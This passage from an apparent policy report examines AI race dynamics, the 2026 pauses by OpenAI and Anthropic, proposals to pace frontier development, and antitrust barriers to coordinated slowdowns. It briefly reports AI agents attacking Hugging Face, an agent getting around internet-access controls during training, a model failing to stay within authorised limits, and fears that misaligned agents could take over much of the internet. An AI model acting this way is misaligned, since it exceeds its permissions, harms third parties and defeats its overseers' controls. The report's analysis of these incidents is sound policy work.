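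People seem to behave this way in experiments too. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants raced an opponent and could choose to develop faster but unsafely. They responded to what the opponent had just done, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Participants in a game have much less to lose than a company, but the result suggests that the companies in second and third place need watching as closely as the leader.

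Selling shares may add to the pressure. Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. In its prospectus, which Tech Trenches quotes, the company warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost revenue. Shareholders may still object when this happens, though there is little sign of objection so far. The shares rose about 8% in early trading on 30 November, when the company announced a delay to its next model. But an index provider was adding the company to its global indexes that day, which required some funds to buy the shares.

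### The pauses of 2026

Both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work in 2026, which would be surprising if the race ruled out all restraint.

| Announced or reported | Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Training by trial and reward for models close to release | Two weeks |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned run of such training | Until 28 August |
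| 31 August | Anthropic | Outside hacking tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks (training environments) |
| By 25 September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Until it was confident in further safeguards |
| 28 September | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |
| 30 November | Anthropic | The start of training for its next model | At least six weeks, to January |

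These pauses required real sacrifices. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished product with a release date, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Anthropic used its delay to move staff to security and monitoring, and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said that no accident had prompted the delay.

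The August and September pauses are easier to explain by self-interest. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and in September another agent got around the controls on its internet access during training. A company whose systems keep breaking into other people's networks faces lawsuits, so it has reason to pause even if its rivals don't. Pausing to fix a fault is also different from giving up a lead for the public's benefit. OpenAI did not stay out of the race for long, since independent testers were working with GPT-6.2 Astra by early December.

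Outsiders can't check Anthropic's latest delay because, as Tech Trenches points out, Anthropic is the only source for both the original November date and the new one. The delay is probably genuine, since the prospectus filed on 26 October had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Meanwhile, the company released new models on 22 September and 9 November.

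Each company decided alone whether to pause and when to resume. The pauses are therefore good evidence that competing companies can restrain themselves for weeks or months, but they provide little evidence about whether several companies would keep a joint agreement once one of them began to fall behind.

### Pacing the frontier

On 12 September Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, arguing that AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly that summer and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet. He thought a slowdown of even a year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it to make models safer.

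Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not happen in strict order. Companies would admit embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law made this difficult. Democratic governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders to confirm that it was. He did not ask anyone to stop training models.

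Altman agreed with the need to "pace the frontier", and Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither reply endorsed the whole plan. Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities out of public use, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. If he is right, the race would continue in private, where rivals and the public could see less of it. The essay also links to an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Signing a letter is much easier than delaying a model, so written support for pacing is weaker evidence than the pauses.

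Karpf doubted that the leader of the race should decide its speed. Anthropic was winning and about to sell shares, and a slowdown that keeps every company in its current position benefits the leader. This is a fair reason to distrust the details of the plan, but it does not show that the danger is imaginary. Amodei did not think voluntary cooperation would be enough either. In a passage of his essay quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, he calls regulation of every US frontier company the most effective method because it covers those unwilling to cooperate.

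Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, made the proposal more specific. He recommended a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. In the meantime, Anthropic would wait 14 days as an experiment. The difference is a rough measure of the race's effect, since the company will wait by itself about a sixth to a quarter as long as it thinks everyone should.

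Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thought the shorter wait of 14 days was almost worthless. He assumed that the critical period would last six generations of models, so the rule would add only 12 weeks in total. Anthropic could also keep using the new model for safety work during the wait, and would itself decide what counted as safety work.

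Amodei still believes that competition can improve safety, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he tells them to explain this to the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then take more interest in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company and that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's example encourages others to race towards more powerful AI as well as better safety. Recruits and customers can reward a practice they know about, such as publishing a safety policy, but they are much less able to reward a company for the pace at which it trains its next model.

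### Zuckerberg's case for the market

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected a coordinated slowdown in September. According to Mathur (2026), in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, he argued that each company already has enough reason to be careful, because customers won't use agents that ignore their instructions and companies are liable for the harm their systems cause. Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking any other company to wait. Zuckerberg also said that Meta had committed most of its computing power to products that serve people, and that others could do the same. This put him closer to Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who has said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*.

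If Zuckerberg is right, AI safety isn't a collective action problem, and the number of companies hardly matters. His argument is strongest for faults that customers can notice. Nobody wants an agent that deletes the wrong files, and a company that fixes this sooner will sell more. Meta's delay shows that a company can still wait when its models are weaker than the leaders' models.

The argument is weaker for harm to other people. Askell and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that customers can't easily judge the safety of a complex AI system, that many victims would not be customers, and that a company can't pay for a disaster larger than its assets. The attack on Hugging Face fits their description, because the agents were part of an internal test and no customer could have avoided them by choosing another product. Liability may fill some of the gap. California sued OpenAI in November, but that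 was four months after the attack. A lawsuit is also a poor remedy for a catastrophe like the one in Gan's model, which might leave nobody to pay damages.

### Racing to publish

Biologists race too, but mostly for priority, the credit for publishing a discovery first. Such a race contributed to the UCSF breach of 1977, though that race was partly commercial, because the rat insulin gene could also be patented. The University of California later went to court over the patent.

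A biologist who loses a race for priority loses the credit for one result but keeps the laboratory and can apply for the next grant, so the discount factor stays high. Journals can also reduce the advantage of publishing first. In 2018 *PLOS Biology* announced that it would consider papers reporting the same finding as a rival's for six months after the rival published. Journals can also refuse to publish someone who broke the rules. He Jiankui announced his edited babies in a video, and no scientific journal is known to have published his account of them. An AI company that breaks a safety promise can sell its model the same day without anyone's permission.

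In biology, publication also keeps one laboratory from staying ahead for long. Similarly, in Gan's model, if every AI company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan adds that real releases come late and incomplete, and also reach foreign rivals. For dangerous capabilities, publication would also give the method to anyone who wanted to misuse it.

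## Does antitrust law stop AI companies from agreeing to slow down?

In Gan's model, a single rule that slowed all three AI companies cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. If the companies wrote such a rule themselves, they would be competitors agreeing to hold back their products. Agreements like that are highly suspect under antitrust law, which protects competition for the benefit of customers and mainly targets firms that cooperate to keep prices high.

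### Two tests for an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody, so courts forbid only unreasonable restraints, which they identify in two main ways.

Most agreements fall under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. If two small companies pool their laboratories to develop a drug that neither could afford to develop alone, the agreement will probably survive, because customers may gain a new product. Under the per se rule, agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output are illegal whatever their justification. If the only three bakers in a town agree to bake fewer loaves, they can't defend the agreement by arguing that people were eating too much bread.

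Customers who win a case under either test can collect three times their loss. Suppose a court finds that an agreement to slow down made each of 20 million AI subscriptions worth $1 a month less for a year. The loss is $240 million, so the damages are $720 million. The Justice Department can also prosecute the clearest violations as crimes, with prison terms of up to ten years for the people responsible.

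Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a company may delay a product on its own. The pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026 therefore pose little legal difficulty, provided each company decided alone. A court can infer an unwritten agreement from how companies behave. But since the Supreme Court decided *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* in 2007, a plaintiff has had to allege more than that competitors did the same thing at the same time.

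### Football and engineers

In a coordinated pause, AI companies would promise their rivals not to build or release certain models. Felstead argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that a court could therefore treat the pause as an output limit and condemn it per se. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, favours narrow legal protection for safety agreements.

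In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court wrote that agreements between competitors to limit output are ordinarily illegal per se, because they are so likely to harm competition. The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which organises American college sport, had restricted how many football games its members could sell to television. The Court did not apply the per se rule to the NCAA, because colleges have to agree on some things, such as the rules of the game, to have any football to sell. It used the rule of reason instead, and the NCAA still lost.

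AI companies would struggle to argue that their product depends on cooperation, since they have sold competing models for years without agreeing on how fast to improve them. They could better argue that a pause would limit only how quickly products improve and would not restrict output, because each company could go on selling its existing models to as many customers as it liked. No court is known to have ruled on this argument for AI. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that plaintiffs could describe such an agreement as restricting output or as slowing innovation.

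Safety is a weak defence for an agreement that restricts competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended an ethical rule that barred members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The association argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition was good, so a court could consider only how the rule affected competition. The Court added that an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Act.

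AI companies that want to slow down together make much the same argument as the engineers, that competition pushes them to cut corners on safety. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from the companies. But people who cross a bridge don't usually hire its engineer either, so the difference is mainly scale.

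Companies would do better to argue that cooperation improves the product. Customers value safety but can't easily judge it, so a common test could help them compare models and make companies compete harder. A court can consider this under the rule of reason because it is a benefit to competition. The argument works well for shared tests but badly for a shared pause, since customers don't get a better choice of products when every company stops at once.

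### Four versions of a pause

In 2023 two AI governance researchers, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposed a scheme for pausing AI development. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a company's model failed, for example by giving real help to someone designing a pathogen, the company would stop certain work on it and notify other developers, who would pause work on similar models. Researchers would investigate the capability and find ways to control it. Work would resume once the models met agreed safety thresholds.

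The legal risk depends on what makes the other companies stop. In the voluntary version, each company decides for itself under public pressure. Felstead thinks this raises little antitrust concern because nobody has agreed to anything. But the lack of an agreement also gives each company little reason to expect its rivals to stop.

In another version, the companies sign an agreement to pause. Felstead considers this the version with the most legal risk, because the companies promise each other to restrict what they supply, and a court could apply the per se rule.

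In the third version, each company signs its own contract with a shared auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead finds this easier to defend because the companies make no direct promises to each other. But a plaintiff would complain that one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.

Recent cases about hotel prices show how a court might treat a shared auditor. In July 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, revived a lawsuit accusing Atlantic City casino hotels of using the same software to fix room rates. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that the judges relied on allegations that the hotels knew their competitors were also supplying private data, mostly followed the software's recommendations, and acted against their individual interests. AI companies with a shared auditor would probably do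 all of these things. But in August 2025 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, upheld the dismissal of a similar case about Las Vegas hotels.

Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) explains that both decisions depended on whether the software pooled competitors' private information. An auditor that kept each company's data separate would therefore be legally safer. But it would still have to tell the other companies when a model failed, or they wouldn't know to pause.

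In the last version, the law requires companies to test their models and pause. A company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its competitors, so the antitrust problem largely disappears. This is a strong reason for Amodei to want his proposed waiting period between models written into law, since companies that agreed on the same period among themselves could face a lawsuit.

### A credible promise is also evidence

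A company considering a pause wants a clear commitment from its rivals, prompt notice of a failed test, a way to check compliance and consequences for cheating. Felstead thinks these features also establish "the existence and terms" of an anticompetitive agreement. Plaintiffs in ordinary cartel cases often have to infer a secret agreement from emails and hotel bills, but a well-designed pause would give them a published contract and a record of who had complied.

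Anthropic has said that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides whether those conditions are met. A pause without these terms carries less legal risk but is much less likely to last.

OpenAI's charter has for years included a promise close to this legal boundary. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that a promise only to stop competing might count as OpenAI's own decision. Assistance would probably need the other company's consent, which could make it an agreement. The clause has never been tested this way, and it is too vague to say exactly when it would apply.

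### Carmakers and clean air

Competitors have used cooperation on technology that would benefit the public to delay that technology. By the 1950s scientists had linked smog in Los Angeles to car exhaust, and American carmakers had begun a joint programme to develop pollution controls. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had secretly agreed not to compete in developing the controls and to install them only on dates they had all accepted.

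According to the government, the carmakers told California that they couldn't fit exhaust controls before the 1967 model year. In 1964 the state approved devices from independent manufacturers, which made controls compulsory for 1966 models. The carmakers then fitted their own in time. They settled in October 1969 through a consent decree, which a court can enforce. They admitted nothing, but the decree barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls and made them license their existing patents on the controls for free.

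Europe had a similar case. Between 2009 and 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group held regular technical meetings about AdBlue, a liquid that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust. They agreed on the size of AdBlue tanks and on how far a car should go between refills. This assured each company that the others would not clean exhaust much better than the law required, although they had the technology. In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. It was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on limiting technical development, with no price fixing.

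The comparison with AI is imperfect, because the carmakers held back technology that protected the public, whereas a pause would hold back technology that may endanger it. But regulators had to rely on the carmakers' engineers to learn what was possible, as they often have to rely on AI companies now. A common safety standard for AI could also discourage companies from doing more than it requires. If all the companies agreed to devote 10% of their computing power to safety, none would gain a reputation by devoting 20%, and Amodei's "Race to the Top" would end.

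Companies that agree to do more than the law requires can still face an antitrust investigation. In 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to limit emissions more strictly than the federal government planned to require. The Justice Department opened an antitrust inquiry and closed it in 2020 without taking action. The deal was easier to defend than a private one because a state government had negotiated it in public.

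The European Commission also told the German carmakers which parts of their cooperation were acceptable. They could standardise the opening through which drivers refill AdBlue, discuss its quality and develop a common software platform for dosing it. Each company could still decide how clean its cars would be. Similarly, AI companies could share testing methods while each decided how safe to make its models, but this would do little to slow a race between them.

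### Why biologists could agree to stop

There is no known antitrust case against a scientific moratorium. The Sherman Act concerns trade or commerce, and the biologists who paused experiments in 1974 sold nothing, so they had no overcharged customers who could sue for triple damages. The influenza researchers who paused theirs in 2012 were in much the same position.

In 1974 it was also less clear whether antitrust law covered the professions. In June 1975, four months after the Asilomar conference, the Supreme Court ruled in *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* that lawyers' professional status did not exempt them from the law or allow them to fix fees. The engineers lost their case three years later. After the moratorium, NIH set the rules for its own grants, and a funder can decide what to pay for without making an agreement with anyone else.

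Biologists' agreements become more exposed to antitrust law as their work becomes commercial. Rival drug companies that agreed today to stop developing a class of medicines could expect the same antitrust questions as AI companies that agreed to slow down. The DNA suppliers' consortium is the closest precedent, because its five founders dominated their market and agreed to refuse certain orders. Nobody is known to have challenged them under antitrust law. They refused very few orders and remained free to compete on price, speed and quality, and the US government was also recommending screening. Similarly, AI companies could probably defend an agreement to block requests for help with biological weapons much more easily than one to delay their next models.

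### The missing guidelines

Until recently, American companies could look up how officials would judge many of their joint projects. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, published guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000. These included "safety zones" for projects the agencies would not normally challenge. Joint research qualified if at least three other independent organisations could do comparable research.

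Few AI companies could have used that zone. If the frontier has six companies, at most three could cooperate and still leave three capable rivals outside, and if it has eight, at most five could. In biology, hundreds of laboratories could collaborate and still leave many more than three outside. An effective pause has to include nearly everyone who could overtake its members, so it would almost always fall outside the zone. The zone also excluded agreements that were illegal per se.

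The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying the document relied on outdated policy statements and did not reflect changes in the law. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chair, dissented. In 2026 the agencies opened a joint inquiry into replacing the guidelines, and some commenters asked for protection for AI safety work. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported in July that the update was in progress. No replacement is known to have appeared by 4 December 2026.

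Two other protections cover sharing information about cyberattacks, but neither covers an agreement to slow down. In a 2014 statement, the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of this kind was unlikely to break antitrust law. Companies could exchange technical details, such as the signature of a malicious program, but not their prices, costs or business plans. In 2015, Congress added an antitrust exemption for sharing such information. That law was set to expire in September 2025, and Congress has since extended it for short periods, so companies can't count on it for a long-term arrangement.

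The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will judge qualifying joint research projects under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times the loss. AI companies could probably use it to develop safety tests together. But the Act expressly excludes agreements that restrict output, so Felstead suggests that Congress amend it to allow temporary restrictions that demonstrably reduce a specific risk.

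### The argument over a waiver

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate discussions between AI companies "or at least enable" them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". In a post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, Altman welcomed federal safety rules but saw no need for the companies to "wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" before beginning work.

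The two positions are compatible, because companies can discuss safety under existing law without being free to agree on a slowdown. The industry seems to have wanted more than a waiver for safety discussions. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported on 7 October that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together.

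Officials were sceptical of the request. Ferguson said in September that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the companies might be trying to keep out competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. According to Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' briefings, Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, thought existing laws were enough to deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said that legitimate cooperation on safety needed no exemption because the law didn't prohibit it.

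Stanley Woodward, who was running the division in September, was more encouraging. He offered a meeting to any frontier laboratory with a concern and cited the 2014 cybersecurity statement as a possible model. The department was also considering new guidance on AI safety. Companies can already request a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed project. There are no known letters about AI safety.

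In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a panel of antitrust experts considered whether competing AI companies should get special protection for slowing down together. Most opposed a formal exemption, but the most common view was that guidance would help. One expert thought the rule of reason could already handle legitimate cooperation but noted that industries had often used safety as an excuse for standards that kept out competitors. Another warned that *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) arguably prevents agencies from weighing safety against lost competition. If that is right, guidance could make it easier to share information but could not make a joint slowdown lawful.

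The Supreme Court dealt with such an excuse in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988). Makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, had paid for new members to join a fire-safety association and vote against allowing plastic conduit in its model code. The steel makers said plastic was dangerous, and some may have believed it, but the Court ruled that antitrust law applied to their campaign. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could face a similar complaint if the companies that founded it wrote tests that only they could afford to pass.

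Agency guidance also can't stop state attorneys general or customers from suing, even if the agency itself promises not to. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies were liable for fixing prices even if federal officials had known about the scheme and gone along with it. A judge may find the agencies' guidance persuasive, but only Congress can grant a reliable exemption.

Congress has considered a limited antitrust exemption for AI. In August, Schnabel and Crane (2026) argued in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* for a bill to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. That exemption, proposed by Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, and Adam Schiff,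 a Democrat from California, would have covered information sharing but would not have authorised a slowdown.

| Protection | What it would cover | Position on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Collaboration guidelines of 2000 | Many joint projects, within limits | Withdrawn; no known replacement |
| Cybersecurity statement of 2014 | Technical information about cyberattacks | A possible model, but no AI version is known |
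| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Joint research and testing | In force, but excludes output limits |
| Amodei's waiver | Certain safety conversations | No sign that the government has granted it |
| Banks-Schiff proposal | Sharing information | Not law |

The defence bill was still unfinished at the start of December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Lawmakers hoped to pass it by the end of the year. If it passes without the exemption, supporters will have to start again in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers.

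### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (another name for xAI) in a federal court in California. They hope to represent subscribers nationwide, and allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, making subscriptions less valuable. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their argument that the law does not let rivals decide for themselves "that competition is too dangerous", which is essentially why the engineers lost in 1978.

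The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also don't object to companies asking the government for regulation. Since 1961 the Supreme Court has protected competitors who lobby together for a law, even if the law would reduce competition.

The public evidence of an agreement looks weak. The plaintiffs rely largely on the public replies to Amodei's essay by Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they also cite a statement that senior employees of several companies signed in July, about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. But that statement asked for government support, which is lobbying, and Musk's "Dario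 is right" doesn't commit his company to any particular limit. The companies also released new models in the weeks after the essay, which suggests they were still competing.

The subscribers would also have to show that they lost something. In a separate case about Google's search agreements, a federal judge in California dismissed consumers' claims because they had no evidence that better search options would have existed without the agreements. AI subscribers would similarly need to show which better model they would have had. This may be easier when a company has publicly delayed a named product, but OpenAI says it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results.

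*SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 16 November 2026) reported that the judge had refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case. SpaceXAI had wanted to use arbitration, a private alternative to court. The ruling concerned procedure, and no court is known to have decided whether the companies made an agreement or whether it would be illegal.

The FTC can also treat a public promise as an invitation to collude, even if no rival accepts it. In 2006 it settled such a case with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, whose chief executive had told stock analysts what prices it would charge if its only rival cooperated. In June 2026 Anthropic said that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. This offer is much more public-spirited, and the FTC might never challenge it, but it also depends on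 what rivals do. Only the FTC can enforce the statute it used against Valassis, so the subscribers could not bring this claim themselves.

### European law

Most frontier companies also sell in the European Union, where Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union applies. It specifically prohibits agreements that limit "technical development", so companies would have little room to argue that a pause is not an output limit. A regulator does not need to prove a formal agreement, because the article also covers concerted practices, in which companies knowingly replace competition with coordination. Mayer Brown reports that the European Commission applies the same reasoning to pricing algorithms.

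European law is more flexible about justifications. An agreement can be exempt if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition. A pause covering every leading company would probably fail the last condition. In 2002 the EU's highest court accepted that a Dutch bar association could restrict partnerships between lawyers and accountants to protect legal ethics. But the court ruled in 2023 that this reasoning doesn't apply to agreements whose object is to restrict competition, and the European Commission would probably put a pause in that category.

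Legislation avoids the antitrust problem in Europe too. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, points out that the EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce their risks. These duties apply to all such developers without any agreement between them.

### What companies can do together

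The table sorts the main forms of cooperation by their legal risk in the United States. The categories are rough because a court would look at the details of each agreement, and no court has yet ruled on an AI safety agreement.

| Cooperation | Legal position | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing alone | Safe | No agreement |
| Lobbying together for a law, or obeying one | Safe | Courts protect lobbying, and compliance isn't conspiracy |
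| Sharing technical details of attacks, flaws and accidents | Safe if business plans stay out of it | Close to the 2014 cybersecurity statement |
| Testing each other's released models | Probably safe | Informs customers and limits nobody's sales |
| Writing common tests | Probably safe if outsiders can take part and each company decides how to respond | Can improve products, but can also exclude rivals |
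| Testing each other's unreleased models | Doubtful | Reveals capabilities and release plans |
| Sharing perplexity scores or training schedules | Doubtful | Makes it easier to coordinate the pace of development |
| Using a shared auditor that triggers pauses | Doubtful | One company's result stops another's work |
| Agreeing on a common capability limit, a joint pause or joint release dates | Probably unlawful without a new law | Looks like an output limit |

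Some lawyers think companies have more room to cooperate than the debate over a waiver suggests. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, says that companies already have several legal routes, with different degrees of protection and oversight. Companies are using some of them. For example, members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in March 2025 to share information about risks, although they have published very few details.

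Antitrust law is a good explanation for why AI companies have not signed a joint pause, but it doesn't explain why they have cooperated so little in ways that carry less legal risk. OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's released models in 2025, but most of their rivals have never done this. The companies could also adopt a common form for reporting accidents without discussing prices or release dates. If they are unsure whether a project is legal, they can ask the Justice Department before they begin.

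## Who is left outside an agreement among three or four AI companies?

Even an agreement that satisfied antitrust law would cover only the companies that joined it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Companies outside such an agreement might undercut it by continuing at full speed while the members hold back. The members might also use it to shut out competitors. The two risks have opposite remedies, because adding companies makes undercutting less likely but subjects more of them to rules they did not write.

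### How far behind are the outsiders?

Undercutting is a serious danger only if the outsiders are close behind. Many of them publish open-weight models. In September 2026 Mozilla, the maker of Firefox and a campaigner for open software, estimated that these models trailed the leading closed American ones by just over four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. Epoch AI has also put the gap at about four months, down from its late 2024 estimate of about a year. On hacking tasks, the UK's AI Security Institute has put it at four to seven months.

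OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. About four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model with similar scores in mathematics and programming.

How far open-weight models lag is a slightly different question from how far Chinese companies lag. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but Mistral, which also releases open-weight models, is French, and some Chinese developers keep their strongest models closed. Early in 2026, Epoch estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

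The true lag is probably longer than any of these figures, because they compare only public models. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. If a leader's unreleased models are four months ahead of its public ones, a rival that trails the public ones by four months is eight months behind. Some developers also tune their models for well-known tests, which makes the models look closer to the frontier than they are.

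### What a long pause would do

Suppose the members of an agreement stop completely while the outsiders continue at their usual pace. If the outsiders are four months behind, they catch up after four months, and after a year they are eight months ahead. If the members instead slow to half speed, they lose half a month of their lead every month, so a four-month lead lasts eight months.

| Members' speed | Outsiders draw level if they are 4 months behind | Outsiders draw level if they are 7 months behind |
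|---|---|---|
| Stopped | After 4 months | After 7 months |
| Half the usual pace | After 8 months | After 14 months |
| Three-quarters of the usual pace | After 16 months | After 28 months |

A mild slowdown can therefore last much longer than a full stop before the members lose their lead. Amodei had in mind a slowdown of a year or two. If the members stopped altogether for that long, outsiders who started four months behind would end up 8 to 20 months ahead.

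The proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days between models is shorter than the lag, but over the six generations of models that Häggström assumed, the waits would total 12 to 18 months. The loss would be smaller if companies can do useful work while they wait. The American law that Amodei wants could bind Meta and xAI but would have little power over a developer in China.

A common limit on capability, such as the one Pachocki proposed, has the same weakness. An outsider four months behind would reach the limit four months after the leaders and could then continue past it alone. If outsiders catch up during a pause, more companies will be at the frontier when it ends, and a renewed agreement will need more signatures.

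Losing the lead matters most if the outsiders are less careful than the members. The Future of Life Institute's July grades are some evidence that they are, because DeepSeek and Mistral scored far below Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But xAI, which signed the White House accord, also failed. A good grade doesn't guarantee safe conduct, since OpenAI's agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face.

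### Would the followers slow down too?

The calculation assumes that the outsiders don't depend on the leaders, but some of their progress comes from copying them. A developer can train its model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. A developer can also copy a published method, hire someone who knows an unpublished one, or learn from a rival's success that an approach works.

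Copying can bring a follower level with the leaders but not past them. Suppose outsiders four months behind catch up at their usual pace and then continue at a third of it, because they have nobody left to copy. After a one-year pause by the leaders, they would be less than three months ahead, instead of the eight they would be at their usual pace. If the leaders also stopped releasing new models, the outsiders would have fewer answers to train on and might take longer to catch up.

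The one-third figure is hypothetical. Nobody has observed how fast the followers would move alone, because the pauses of 2026 lasted only weeks or months and never covered all the leaders at once. Chinese developers also do original research. DeepSeek, for example, published the training method behind R1, and other companies then copied it. The followers would most likely slow down only partly, as rivals do in Gan's model when one lab slows. The members might then lose little in a pause somewhat longer than the lag, but they would almost certainly lose the lead if they paused for several years.

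Members could try to get the outsiders to join. Chinese companies have some interest in safety. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has set up a team to study the risks of more capable AI, according to a Reuters report cited by Tom's Hardware. But none of the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published a safety policy by November 2025. Governments may have to make the agreement instead. On 22 September 2026, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI, according to Stan.

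The alternative is to slow the outsiders by restricting their supplies. The United States has limited exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, and OpenAI reportedly supports a bipartisan effort in Congress to tighten the limits. Chips are a point of control in AI, as mail-order DNA is in biology. But a Chinese developer may doubt that an agreement is about safety if the companies behind it are also trying to cut off the developer's chips.

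### One release is enough

Open-weight models raise a further problem because a company can't withdraw one after finding a fault, as it could if the model ran only on its own computers. In February 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with researchers who applied for access, and about a week later someone posted them online for anyone to download.

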